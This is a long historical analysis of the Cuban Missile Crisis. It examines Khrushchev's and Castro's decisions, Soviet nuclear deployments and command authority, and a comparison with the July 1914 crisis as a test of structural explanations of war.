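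Kennedy very probably read Tuchman's book and admired it. He urged it on his aides and wanted officers to have copies, though he doubted that Navy officers would read them. It is much harder to name a decision that the book changed. When he argued with the Chiefs about Berlin, he described a chain of reprisals that could have come from Tuchman, but any president who knew the war plans for Berlin could have worked it out himself.

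### Whether a mistaken lesson can help

Tuchman may also have been wrong about 1914. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued from 1961 that Germany's leaders had knowingly accepted the risk of a general war to gain power in Europe, and later that they had wanted one. If he was right, better communication would not have kept the peace, though a firmer warning might have. Danforth (2015), in *Can History Save the World?*, points out that Fischer's reading of 1914 could have supported a disastrous policy in 1962. He quotes another writer who called Tuchman's work "one of the most helpful incorrect books of all time".

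A false account of one crisis can help a leader handle another if the second crisis happens to resemble that account. In October 1962 the resemblance depended mainly on whether Khrushchev wanted a war, which Kennedy could not have learned from any history of 1914. Danforth observes that Neville Chamberlain was also trying to avoid another 1914 when he signed the Munich Agreement with Hitler in 1938. Like Kennedy, Chamberlain gave his opponent room to maneuver, but Hitler used it to prepare for war. Kennedy either judged Khrushchev better than Chamberlain had judged Hitler or was luckier.

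A president can check part of Tuchman's lesson without settling what happened in 1914. If the analogy makes him worry about rigid plans, he can ask his own commanders what they will do after the first shot and find out whether he could stop them.

Kennedy and his advisers drew on several precedents. Besides Munich, LeMay cited the landing of US Marines in Lebanon in 1958 as proof that Moscow backed off when Washington stood firm. Anderson thought the situation was Korea "all over again". Kennedy recalled 1956, when the Soviets crushed the Hungarian uprising while Britain was attacking Egypt, and feared that an American attack on Cuba would give them similar cover in Berlin. Each man's example supported the policy he already leaned towards, so the analogies are poor evidence of what persuaded anyone.

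Kennedy's advisers used Pearl Harbor to judge how the United States should act, not to predict what the Soviets would do. Rusk said that the Japanese attack had given Americans a clear conscience in the Second World War, and he wanted them to have one again if they had to fight. Robert Kennedy objected that a sneak attack would put the United States in Japan's place. His argument may have been harder to answer than LeMay's because it did not depend on guessing Khrushchev's intentions. But the claim that it turned the debate comes largely from *Thirteen Days*, and History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* disputes it.

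After the crisis, Kennedy's confidants revived Munich as a slur. They published an article charging that "Adlai wanted a Munich" because Adlai Stevenson had suggested giving up bases. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) argues that Kennedy sacrificed both Stevenson and the truth about how the crisis had ended. The public came to believe that firmness had worked and that only an appeaser would have made a trade.

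### Kennedy's part in causing the crisis

Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library for 23 years, has done much to correct this version. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, he uses the tapes to reject Robert Kennedy's portrait of himself as a dove. He also concludes, in a passage Schwarz quotes, that John Kennedy and his administration "bore a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis. After the Bay of Pigs, they turned to sabotage and assassination plots and held large military exercises in the Caribbean. They also put the Jupiters within range of Moscow. Khrushchev reportedly complained to a confidant in May 1962 that the Americans had surrounded his country with bases.

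Schwarz adds that Kennedy could have privately offered to exchange the missiles in the six days before his television address. He met Gromyko during that time but did not make the offer. Nobody can know whether a private offer would have led to the same settlement with much less danger or let Khrushchev stall until the missiles were ready.

Stern's criticism does not support structural determinism. If Kennedy's hostility to Castro helped bring the missiles to Cuba, then a leader's choices mattered before October as well as during it. The criticism does reduce the credit Kennedy deserves, since he had created some of the danger he escaped. But the Eisenhower administration had already agreed to send the Jupiters and begun planning the exile landing, and Bernstein holds Kennedy only partly responsible for the missiles in Turkey. In the revised history he draws from Stern, Schwarz calls Kennedy's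 actions during the crisis itself "reasonable, responsible, and courageous".

### Another president

Any comparison between Kennedy and another president has to specify when the other president takes office. Someone who took office instead of Kennedy in January 1961 might have invaded Cuba that year, or might have left Castro alone, in which case Khrushchev might never have sent the missiles. Someone who took over on 16 October 1962 would have inherited the missiles, the public warnings and the same advisers, so that comparison better tests how much the handling of the crisis depended on Kennedy.

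Stern writes that if Robert Kennedy had been president and the views he expressed in the ExComm had prevailed, "nuclear war would have been the nearly certain outcome". That is too confident. History News Network calls Robert Kennedy one of the most contentious hawks from the first day to the last, yet Meeker's minutes show that he opposed a strike on 19 October. He was speaking as an adviser, who can test an aggressive idea knowing that someone else will decide. Lyndon Johnson, the vice-president, is a more natural substitute for President Kennedy. The president did not tell him about the trade, so Johnson's part in the crisis reveals little about whether he would have offered one.

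The effect of replacing Kennedy on the risk of nuclear war depends on two differences in probability. The first, *d*, is how much likelier another president would have been to attack. The second, *r*, is how much likelier an attack was than the blockade to end in nuclear war. If those were the only two options, and each was equally dangerous whoever ordered it, replacing Kennedy would have raised the risk by *d* × *r*. With invented values of 40 percentage points for *d* and 25 for *r*, the risk would have risen by 10 points. If *r* were only 2 points, it would have risen by 0.8 points, and the choice of president would hardly have affected the risk.

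Estimating *d* would require evidence of what the other candidate advised in private before he knew the result, and of how he behaved in crises where he had the final say. The estimate would also have to allow for Kennedy's change of mind, because he might have attacked as readily as anyone else if a newspaper had revealed the missiles on 17 October. American tapes provide little evidence about *r*, which depends on what Khrushchev and the Soviet commanders in Cuba would have done once American bombs had killed their troops.

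## Whether the American models fit Soviet and Cuban decisions

Washington did not know that Soviet commanders in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons available if American aircraft bombed the missile sites. Allison had almost no evidence from inside the Soviet or Cuban governments when he built his three models, so he had to guess how they made decisions. Historians now have notes from Presidium meetings and many Soviet military papers. Russia's defence ministry declassified more than thirty of these papers in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*.

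### How Khrushchev decided

On 21 May 1962, Khrushchev raised the idea of sending missiles to Cuba with the Defense Council, a senior body that he chaired. Three days later, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov, proposed 24 launchers for the R-12, a medium-range missile, and 16 for the longer-range R-14 (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962, *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*). The Presidium approved the plan the same day. Ivanov (1962), in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum*, recorded that all the members spoke and approved it unanimously, subject to Castro's agreement.

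Later accounts describe more doubt. According to HistoryNet, Deputy Premier Anastas Mikoyan warned that the island's thin canopy of palms would not hide the launchers. He thought the Americans would bomb them and kill Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do then. Khrushchev told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore." The legible part of Ivanov's notes contains no objection from Mikoyan or anyone else, so either Mikoyan gave his warnings in other conversations or Ivanov left them out.

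Khrushchev then sent Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Strategic Missile Forces, to Havana with Sharaf Rashidov, a party official who nominally led the delegation. Castro agreed, and both men came back confident that palm trees would conceal the missiles. Mikoyan thought Biryuzov was a fool, according to *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kramer (1995) points out in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that Moscow did not consult or even inform its East European allies.

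Khrushchev's colleagues had only his proposal to consider, whereas Kennedy's advisers had several. A Model I analyst could list alternatives, such as a public defence treaty or Soviet troops without long-range missiles, but none of the surviving notes shows anyone in Moscow comparing them.

### Cuba, the missile balance and Berlin

Khrushchev gave his own explanation at a Presidium meeting that began on 22 October, as he waited for Kennedy's television address. "We wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba," he said, according to the notes in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). Because he was speaking in private, the remark is better evidence than his memoirs. But the plan was already collapsing, and defending Cuba was the most respectable reason he could give for it. Ivanov's notes from May describe the subject of the discussion as aid to Cuba,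 so Khrushchev had not invented that reason in October.

In *Blundering on the brink* (2023), Radchenko and Zubok also emphasize emotion. They think Khrushchev resented American assertiveness in Europe and feared that an invasion of Cuba would humiliate Moscow. Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, a reworded version of their article, adds that Khrushchev worried about China, which could have used the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism.

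The wish to defend Cuba does not explain why Khrushchev chose missiles that could reach the United States. A few Soviet regiments there might have deterred an invasion, since an American attack would have killed Soviet soldiers. The Soviet Union had only about 42 intercontinental missiles, so the 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have almost doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles within range of American territory. Khrushchev may have cared most about Cuba and also valued this change in the missile balance.

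The evidence for a Berlin motive is weaker. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 39* (1962), Khrushchev discussed the timetable for the missiles on 1 July and then led his colleagues in re-examining policy on West Berlin, which they had not discussed for months. He may have hoped to negotiate from a stronger position once the missiles were ready, but discussing both subjects at one meeting does little to show that he sent the missiles for that purpose.

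Deterrence alone does not easily explain the secrecy, because missiles the Americans did not know about could not discourage them from invading. Secrecy made sense if Khrushchev expected Kennedy to stop the shipments and wanted to announce the missiles once it was too late. At the October meeting he regretted that the Soviet Union had not delivered everything it wanted to or published its treaty with Cuba.

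### What arrived in Cuba

The Soviet General Staff named the deployment Operation Anadyr, after a river in the Arctic, to mislead anyone who heard of it. The first six missiles reached the port of Casilda on 9 September, and the first nuclear warheads arrived on 4 October. Major General Igor Statsenko wrote in his *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962, Wilson Center Digital Archive) that by 22 October, 24 of the planned 35 ships had brought 7,956 people and 42 R-12 missiles, six of which were for training; the R-14 missiles never arrived.

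The National Security Archive (2013) used Statsenko's figures and other Soviet documents to reconstruct the nuclear arsenal in Cuba. That reconstruction and Coleman's figures for troops and missiles show how much American intelligence missed.

| | In Cuba | What American officials knew or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | About 42,000 | About half that number |
| R-12 missiles | 42, including six for training | 33 located |
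| Warheads for R-12 missiles | 36 | None located, though planners assumed that some were there |
| Warheads for short-range weapons | 98 | None located, and planners discounted the possibility |

Another 24 warheads, for the missing R-14s, stayed aboard the ship *Aleksandrovsk* in a Cuban port, bringing the total to 158. Of the short-range warheads, 80 were for cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, 12 were for Luna rockets and six were bombs for IL-28 aircraft. American analysts mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon. They saw the Lunas in photographs by 25 October and knew the rockets could carry nuclear warheads, but did not think any had reached Cuba.

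Statsenko also reported that all 24 of his launchers were ready on 27 October, far more than the six to eight operational missiles that Norris counts for the following day. But most of the warheads were in a depot 110 to 480 kilometres from the regiments, and he estimated that two regiments would need 14 to 16 hours to fire. The third had needed 24 hours until its men drove their warheads 500 kilometres across the island on the night of 26 October, which cut the time to ten. Statsenko had reason to exaggerate his division's readiness but no obvious reason to invent these delays.

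What the Americans didn't know could have influenced their decision in either direction. Knowing about the 98 short-range warheads would have given them a strong reason not to invade. But as Vandenbroeck notes, if they had known that the long-range missiles needed at least ten hours to prepare for launch, the case for bombing them first would have been stronger.

### Why American aircraft could see the launch sites

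Allison and Zelikow thought Soviet crews left the missile sites exposed because they were following procedures from home, where nobody had needed to hide such sites. Radchenko and Zubok reject this explanation. They argue that everyone involved understood the need for concealment and that the operation failed because Khrushchev received bad advice but not the corrections to it.

Statsenko surveyed the island in July and found that palm groves would be almost useless as cover. He counted about 50 trees per hectare, with crowns three or four metres across, and estimated that they hid one-sixteenth of the ground. His officers inspected 151 areas on foot to find ten launch areas. His superiors twice refused the areas he thought best, first because they did not match the General Staff's directive and then because they lay under an international air route. The Cuban government insisted that no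 area exceed 500 hectares or displace more than eight families, which forced the units to crowd their equipment together.

The division tried hard to hide what it was doing. Soldiers unloaded missiles only at night. When moving them, they wore Cuban uniforms and used memorized Spanish phrases because their commanders had forbidden them to give orders in Russian. Cuban forces staged road accidents along the routes and sent out decoy convoys. These efforts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the men never thought of concealment because it wasn't in their manuals.

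Some of the failures do look like the result of routine. The division packed its standard camouflage nets for an unfamiliar island, much as Model II predicts. The nets were coloured for temperate vegetation and stood out against tropical leaves. The division also planned to put its troops in covered shelters, but the ground was too wet, so it used tents that were plainly visible from the air.

Haste made these problems worse. On 8 September the General Staff shortened the deadline for readying the missiles, so the crews worked around the clock through the rainy season and had no time to finish the camouflage. The General Staff had also sent the missile division after most of the other units, although the missiles took the longest to prepare. According to the Wilson Center, troops asked throughout the spring and summer for equipment that could survive the climate, but Moscow did nothing until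 August.

The officers who explained the failure afterwards had their own reputations to protect. Biryuzov (1962), in *Some Conclusions and Suggestions concerning the Operations of the Missile Troops*, blamed the troops for a "careless attitude" towards concealment and left out his own advice about palm trees. Statsenko blamed the planners. His figures also need checking, since he counts 83 American flights over Cuba in August and September but only 71 in the whole period before 22 October. But both agreed that the General Staff had controlled too much from Moscow, and the refusal of the better sites supports their view.

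On balance, haste and bad advice explain the exposed sites better than routine does, while routine explains the nets. Radchenko and Zubok are probably right that officers in Moscow did not want to reopen a plan that Khrushchev had approved. They write that the news about the palms "apparently never reached" him. The original requests for other sites would be better evidence than a report written after the failure. Much of this criticism predates the 2022 release, because the National Security Archive published a report by Statsenko in English in 2013.

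Better sites might only have delayed discovery. Statsenko thought no cover story could conceal such a large force for long. The Soviet air-defence units were ready on 1 October but did not receive permission to switch on their radar until 26 October, and he could not say why.

### Whether Pliyev could use nuclear weapons

General Issa Pliyev commanded all the Soviet forces in Cuba. He could not fire the R-12s without an order from Moscow and, as far as historians know, did not have the codes. The short-range weapons did not require codes. Historians disagree about whether he had pre-delegated authority to use them, meaning permission to fire without asking Moscow once stated conditions arose.

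| Date | Evidence | What Pliyev could do with short-range nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1962 | Recollections of General Anatoly Gribkov and other veterans, from 1992 onwards | Use them against an American landing, on Malinovsky's spoken instructions |
| 8 September | Draft order that Malinovsky never signed | Use them if the United States attacked and he could not reach Moscow |
| 22 October | Telegram from Malinovsky | Prepare to repel an invasion, but without nuclear warheads |
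| 27 October | Telegram from Malinovsky | Use none without orders from Moscow |

The National Security Archive suggests that Malinovsky favoured the draft and that Khrushchev probably did not approve it. The draft fits Gribkov's recollection of the spoken instructions, but it could also have shaped that recollection, because he had the document with him when he described the instructions thirty years later.

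Khrushchev considered allowing nuclear use on the evening of 22 October, before he had seen Kennedy's speech. The notes in *Presidium Protocol 60* first record that the forces should not use atomic weapons initially, then describe using tactical ones against an airborne assault while holding back the strategic missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. The telegram he sent Pliyev that day excluded the warheads from the weapons Pliyev could use.

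Five days later, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, wrote to Pliyev under their code names: "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons". The ban covered the cruise missiles, the Lunas and the aircraft as well as the long-range missiles. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect support for Gribkov, arguing that Moscow would not have needed to forbid something its commanders did not think they could do. The word "confirm" suggests a simpler reading, that Malinovsky was repeating the 22 October restriction in reply to a message from Pliyev.

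The signed orders show that Pliyev had no authority to use nuclear weapons from 22 October onward. His authority before then is uncertain. He might not have obeyed if the Americans had invaded. His units had the warheads and the means to launch them, and bombing might have cut their contact with Moscow. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo. That is too confident for the last days of October, when Moscow had expressly forbidden their use, but an attack on Cuba was still much riskier than Kennedy's advisers supposed.

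### From 24 to 28 October

Khrushchev began to retreat before he admitted it. On the morning of 23 October, after reading Kennedy's speech, the Presidium recalled most of the ships that had not yet reached Cuba. It let the *Aleksandrovsk* and four submarines continue, including the B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev was still publicly denouncing the blockade on 24 October, but he also wrote to the philosopher Bertrand Russell that the Soviet Union "will not take any reckless decisions" and suggested a summit meeting, as Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Suggests Summit* records.

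Khrushchev made the important decision on 25 October. The notes in Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) record his proposal to dismantle the missile installations if the United States promised not to touch Cuba, and to let UN inspectors verify the dismantling. His colleagues called this "a correct and reasonable tactic". His private letter to Kennedy on 26 October put the offer in vaguer terms. Meanwhile, Statsenko's staff in Cuba were looking for new launch areas where the missiles might survive an air attack, and they reported the plan to their superiors the same day the letter went to Washington.

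By 27 October Khrushchev had become more hopeful. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records him asking whether the Americans could attack at once and answering, "I think they will not bring themselves to do it." He still wanted to remove the missiles, but he thought that if he could also get rid of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". All his colleagues agreed, and he dictated the second letter to Kennedy, which left out Pakistan.

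Khrushchev gave up his public demand within a day. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the U-2, a message from Castro had alarmed him, and Soviet intelligence was warning of an invasion. In Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he recalled hearing that an invasion was probably unavoidable unless he reached an agreement quickly. The 28 October notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) open with him saying that he had ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked, and then, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." Dobrynin's report of his meeting with Robert Kennedy appears only later in the notes, which fits The American Interest's view that Khrushchev had decided before he knew about the private offer on the Jupiters.

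These notes also help with the dispute over whether American nuclear superiority made Khrushchev retreat. They repeatedly mention an attack on Cuba, and on 22 October Khrushchev feared that a Soviet response to one "could escalate into a large-scale war". The notes do not mention the ratio of long-range weapons or the alert of American bombers. This suggests that Khrushchev retreated because American conventional strength near Cuba made an attack credible and he feared what would follow it. However, the notes reduce hours of discussion to a page or two, so the absence of a subject is only modest evidence that nobody raised it.

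The order of events suggests that Khrushchev raised his demands when he thought an invasion was less likely and lowered them when he thought it was close. Two days after the settlement he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that "we really were on the verge of war", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). An imminent invasion was a convenient way to justify his retreat, but his change of mind between 27 and 28 October is consistent with his claim.

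### Castro's own calculations

According to Vandenbroeck, Castro accepted the missiles as Cuba's contribution to the socialist camp's struggle with the United States. He also wanted a legal basis for them, so in late June he sent his brother Raúl, the defence minister, to Moscow to negotiate a defence agreement, which Khrushchev then kept secret. Only about fifteen Cubans knew about the missiles by the end of the preparations, so Cuban agencies had little chance to influence the decision.

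On the night of 26 October Castro expected an attack within hours. He sent Khrushchev a letter that, according to Vandenbroeck, requested a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev remembered it as a proposal to strike before the Americans could destroy the missiles, without the condition that they invade first. Castro later denied making any such proposal. At about the same time, he sent a much more careful suggestion through the Soviet ambassador. He wanted Moscow to announce that the weapons in Cuba were under exclusive Soviet control, so that Washington could not treat the confrontation as one with Cuba alone. The Presidium approved the suggestion on 27 October.

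The letter horrified Khrushchev, but it had some logic. An invasion would probably have ended the Cuban government and killed many Cubans whether or not anyone used nuclear weapons. Castro therefore had less to lose from escalation than Khrushchev, whose country could still avoid a war. Mikoyan, who came to know the Cuban leaders well that November, was surprised by their willingness to "die beautifully".

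Khrushchev ignored Castro's interests when he settled the crisis. In May the Presidium had made its approval of the deployment depend on Castro's consent, but the notes of 25 October contain no plan to ask him before offering UN inspectors access to Cuba. Khrushchev dictated a letter to Castro on 28 October, after deciding to dismantle the missiles. *Castro's Speech*, an introduction to a secret speech Castro gave in 1968, describes the speech as his most extensive account of the crisis and as useful evidence of how the crisis soured relations with Moscow.

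### The warheads that remained in November

Mikoyan went to Havana in early November to repair the alliance. Zubok (1995), in *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*, considers Mikoyan's talks with Castro a turning point in relations between the two countries. Mikoyan first assured the Cubans that they would keep every weapon except those Khrushchev had promised Kennedy he would withdraw. Kennedy did not know about the 98 short-range warheads, so Mikoyan's assurance covered them.

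On 8 November Mikoyan suggested to Moscow that Soviet specialists train Cubans to operate the remaining weapons and gradually hand the weapons over to them. Foreign Minister Gromyko approved this the next day. Khrushchev then agreed to withdraw the IL-28 bombers as well, which made the Cubans suspect that more concessions would follow. Mikoyan told Castro on 13 November that very powerful weapons would stay and that even inspectors on the ground could hardly find the warheads.

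Mikoyan changed his mind over the following week. Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the UN that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control Cuba and should not leave it with nuclear weapons. In a cable of 22 November he proposed telling Castro that an "unpublished law" prevented the Soviet Union from transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. The National Security Archive thinks he probably made the law up. Moscow approved within hours. That evening Castro argued at length with Mikoyan, pointing out that the Americans did not know about the warheads and that Cuba could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused. The last warheads left the port of Mariel aboard the *Arkhangelsk* on 1 December.

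However, in a cable dated 20 November, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to send all 98 warheads home on a different ship, the *Atkarsk*. If the date is right, the defence ministry was preparing to withdraw the warheads two days before Mikoyan made his proposal, and Mikoyan may have had less influence on the decision than the other cables suggest. But the published text is a transcription, and the transcriber may have got the date wrong.

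### Which model fits Moscow and Havana

No single model fits all of the Soviet government's decisions. Model I's focus on one decision-maker fits, because Khrushchev proposed both the deployment and the withdrawal and his colleagues approved them. But in May he did not weigh alternatives as the model requires. He came closer to doing so in October, when he adjusted his demands to the risk of an attack. Model II helps explain the nets, the tents and some of the planning, though orders from the top did more damage than routines did.

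Model III fits least well until November, when Mikoyan apparently changed Soviet policy by reporting what he had learned in Havana. Even then he was persuading a small group of superiors, and there is little sign of officials trading concessions. The notes may omit some disagreement, because Soviet officials who opposed Khrushchev had good reason to keep their objections out of the written record. American officials could contradict Kennedy without much danger, and his tapes recorded them doing so.

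Castro's personal judgement best explains Cuba's decisions on the available evidence, though much of that evidence comes from Castro himself. He pursued clear aims consistently, which fits Model I, but he accepted risks that would have appalled the leaders of either superpower. His example counts against the view that fear of nuclear war restrains every leader. If he had controlled the warheads, the crisis might have ended differently, even with the same weapons and geography.

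Mikoyan's objections in the spring are also hard for structural determinism to explain. He belonged to the same leadership as Khrushchev, faced the same missile balance and foresaw that the Americans would find the launchers. If the later accounts of his warnings are accurate, a Soviet government under Mikoyan might never have sent the missiles.

New documents could overturn some of these judgements. A signed order from the summer would settle whether Pliyev ever had authority to use nuclear weapons, and the message he sent before the telegram of 27 October might show what he thought he was allowed to do. Fuller minutes from May could show whether anyone besides Mikoyan resisted the plan. But Radchenko and Zubok expect Russia to reverse its recent openness, and the Cuban government has released only some of its records, among them part of Castro's 1968 speech.

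## Whether comparing July 1914 with October 1962 can test structural explanations

Even complete Soviet and Cuban records would describe only one crisis, and nobody can rerun it with other leaders. Scholars therefore compare it with a similar crisis that ended differently, usually that of July 1914, when a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into the First World War.

### What a pair of cases can show

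If the same pressures were present in two crises and only one ended in war, those pressures were not enough to produce war, though they may still have been necessary for it. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, express a necessary cause as a counterfactual in which the event would not have happened without the cause. Rival alliances could be necessary for a general war and still exist through decades of peace.

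The pair is also weak evidence against the more cautious view that structure only makes war likely. Suppose each crisis had a 70 per cent chance of ending in war, whoever was in charge. The chance that exactly one would end in war is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, so different outcomes would be unsurprising even if the leaders had made no difference. The pair counts against strict determinism only if the structural pressures were alike in both crises.

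### How alike the crises were

| | July–August 1914 | October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Twelve days from Austria's ultimatum to Britain's entry | Thirteen days from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's announcement |
| Governments involved | Five great powers and Serbia | Two superpowers and Cuba |
| Alliance commitments | Germany backed Austria-Hungary; France and Russia were allies; Britain was uncommitted | The United States had promised to defend Turkey and West Berlin; the Soviet treaty with Cuba was unpublished |
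| Military timetables | German mobilization included an advance into Belgium | Both leaders could keep forces on alert without attacking |
| Gains from striking first | General staffs favoured the offensive and expected a few days' lead to matter greatly | An American strike might have destroyed most Soviet long-range weapons, but perhaps not all |
| Weapons | Conventional | Nuclear and conventional |
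| Secrecy | Most of Europe learned how harsh Austria's demands were only on 23–24 July | Khrushchev hid the missiles, and Kennedy hid their discovery for six days |
| Contact between leaders | Mostly telegrams through ambassadors and foreign ministries | Private letters and meetings with Dobrynin |

The two periods look more alike than they were because historians chose when to start counting the days. Britain entered the war 37 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June. In 1962, only Washington knew about the confrontation for the first six of the thirteen days, so Washington and Moscow had less than a week to deal with each other before Khrushchev gave way.

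The number of governments is a bigger difference. The six governments involved in July 1914 formed fifteen pairs, and the two governments in any pair could misunderstand each other or make a promise that alarmed a third government. In October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba formed only three pairs.

The two crises also had similarities. Both began with a government that hoped to present its rivals with a fait accompli. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia before Russia could respond, and Khrushchev wanted the missiles in place before Kennedy found them. Both governments based their plans on a misjudgment of how another power would react. In each crisis, leaders also feared losing prestige abroad and support at home if they backed down.

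### Coding leaders' messages

In the 1960s, Holsti, Brody and North at Stanford University tried to compare the crises with numbers. *Violencia y hostilidad* (2021), a Spanish text of that work, divides each exchange between states into four steps. One side acts, the other side's leaders perceive the act, they express an intention of their own, and they act in turn. Russia, for instance, meant its partial mobilization of 29 July only to deter Austria-Hungary, but German leaders saw a serious threat and within hours threatened to mobilize too. An analyst who looks only at actions assumes that any leader would have interpreted them the same way.

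The researchers collected documents signed by the leaders and senior diplomats of the five great powers between 27 June and 4 August 1914. They found more than 5,000 statements of perception or feeling, of which 986 expressed hostility between the two coalitions. Judges rated the intensity of each statement from 1 to 9. They also rated the violence of 354 military events taken from histories and newspapers. The researchers split the crisis into twelve periods with equal amounts of documentation, so one early period lasted two weeks and several late ones lasted a day.

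Holsti and colleagues measured five attitudes, including hostility, frustration and friendship. Hostility correlated with violent action at 0.64 and was the only one that still predicted violence after they controlled for the others. The actions of Britain, France and Russia (the Triple Entente) followed those of their opponents fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.68. For Germany and Austria-Hungary (the Dual Alliance), the correlation was only 0.46, and their leaders' own statements of intent were a better guide to what they did. Holsti and colleagues concluded that the Alliance's leaders exaggerated the hostility of their opponents' moves, while the Entente's leaders underestimated it.

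Holsti, Brody and North (1964) found a different pattern in the 1962 crisis. *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models* reported that both sides perceived each other's actions fairly accurately and responded at a similar level. When one government tried to slow or reverse the escalation, the other generally recognized the attempt and did likewise.

The psychologist David Winter found a similar contrast by another method. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (2003), he studied how British and German newspapers and diplomats reported each side's statements in 1914. They played up the desire for power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's, which increased the sense of threat. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspaper coverage in 1962.

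If these results are right, perception is a plausible reason why one crisis escalated and the other did not. But the evidence that the Entente's leaders underestimated the threat in 1914 comes mostly from five of the twelve periods. In those five, the researchers scored the hostility the leaders perceived as zero on a scale that starts at 1, presumably because they had found no statements expressing it. These periods produce the five largest apparent underestimates. In the other seven, the leaders' perceptions scored higher than their opponents' actions four times and lower three times.

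Hostility and violence also both rose as war approached, and any two rising series will correlate. If we number the periods from 1 to 12, those numbers correlate with violence at about 0.7 for the Alliance and 0.8 for the Entente, at least as strongly as any of the perception measures do. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether hostile perceptions caused the violence or just rose along with it.

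Other problems come from the documents. Diplomats write partly to persuade, and German leaders in July 1914 were eager to make Russia look like the aggressor, so a hostile message might not record what its writer believed. Averages for a whole coalition also hide disagreements within it. Researchers publishing in 1964 could not use Kennedy's tapes or the Presidium's notes from the 1962 crisis. Their finding that each side perceived the other accurately applies, at most, to the direction of the other's moves, since Washington badly underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba.

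Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used the same kind of coding to study how stress affected leaders' sense of time and of the options open to themselves, their allies and their opponents. This bears on structural determinism because leaders who believe they have no alternative may behave as if their situation had determined their choice, even when an outsider can see other options.

### What the governments of 1914 wanted

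The political scientist Jack Levy examined the options in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990) and reworked his answer for the volume he edited with Goertz. He distinguished four possible outcomes: a negotiated peace in which Serbia made large concessions; a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia; a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France; and a world war that Britain also joined. He then used the historical record to work out how each government ranked them.

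| Government | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Russia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| Serbia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
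| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | Unclear | Unclear |

All six governments preferred a negotiated peace to a world war. Levy explains the war that followed as the result of a series of decisions, each of which narrowed the options for the next. On 5–6 July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which would not have attacked Serbia without that promise. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, made the promise because he expected Britain to stay neutral, at least at first. His mistake was understandable, because even the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was unsure what Britain would do, and on 27 July five ministers warned that they would resign if the cabinet decided to fight for France.

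Austria-Hungary then lost the advantage of speed. The Hungarian prime minister opposed war until 14 July, many soldiers were on harvest leave until the following week, and its leaders wanted the French president to leave Russia first. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on 23 July, by which time much of Europe's sympathy over the assassination had faded.

Grey finally gave Germany a clear warning on 29 July. Before dawn the next day, Bethmann sent Vienna two telegrams urging it to accept mediation and halt its army in Belgrade. But Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia, and Helmuth von Moltke, head of the German general staff, was telling his Austrian counterpart to press on. The Austrian general complained that it was unclear whether Bethmann or Moltke ruled in Berlin.

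Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann was reacting to news from Russia, not to Grey. Levy replies that the tone of the telegrams changed sharply only after the message from London arrived. If Levy is right, an earlier British warning would probably have prevented war that summer. He still thinks war was already likely when the archduke died. In his view, the leaders' mistakes mattered less than the interests and constraints they started with, and those constraints caused some of the mistakes.

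Levy accepts that a comparison could prove him wrong, and in a footnote he suggests looking for crises in which governments had equally incompatible aims and equally severe constraints but skilful management kept the peace. October 1962 is not such a crisis. In 1914, the most Serbia would concede was less than Austria would accept, and two great powers preferred a local war to any settlement Serbia could offer. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both preferred an available bargain to war. Khrushchev could also make it without Castro's consent, whereas Bethmann had to persuade the government in Vienna.

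However, this difference is only partly structural. Kennedy was more willing than most of his advisers to give up the Jupiter missiles, so the range of acceptable bargains depended partly on who was president. An analyst who treats leaders' preferences as part of the situation assumes much of what the comparison is meant to test.

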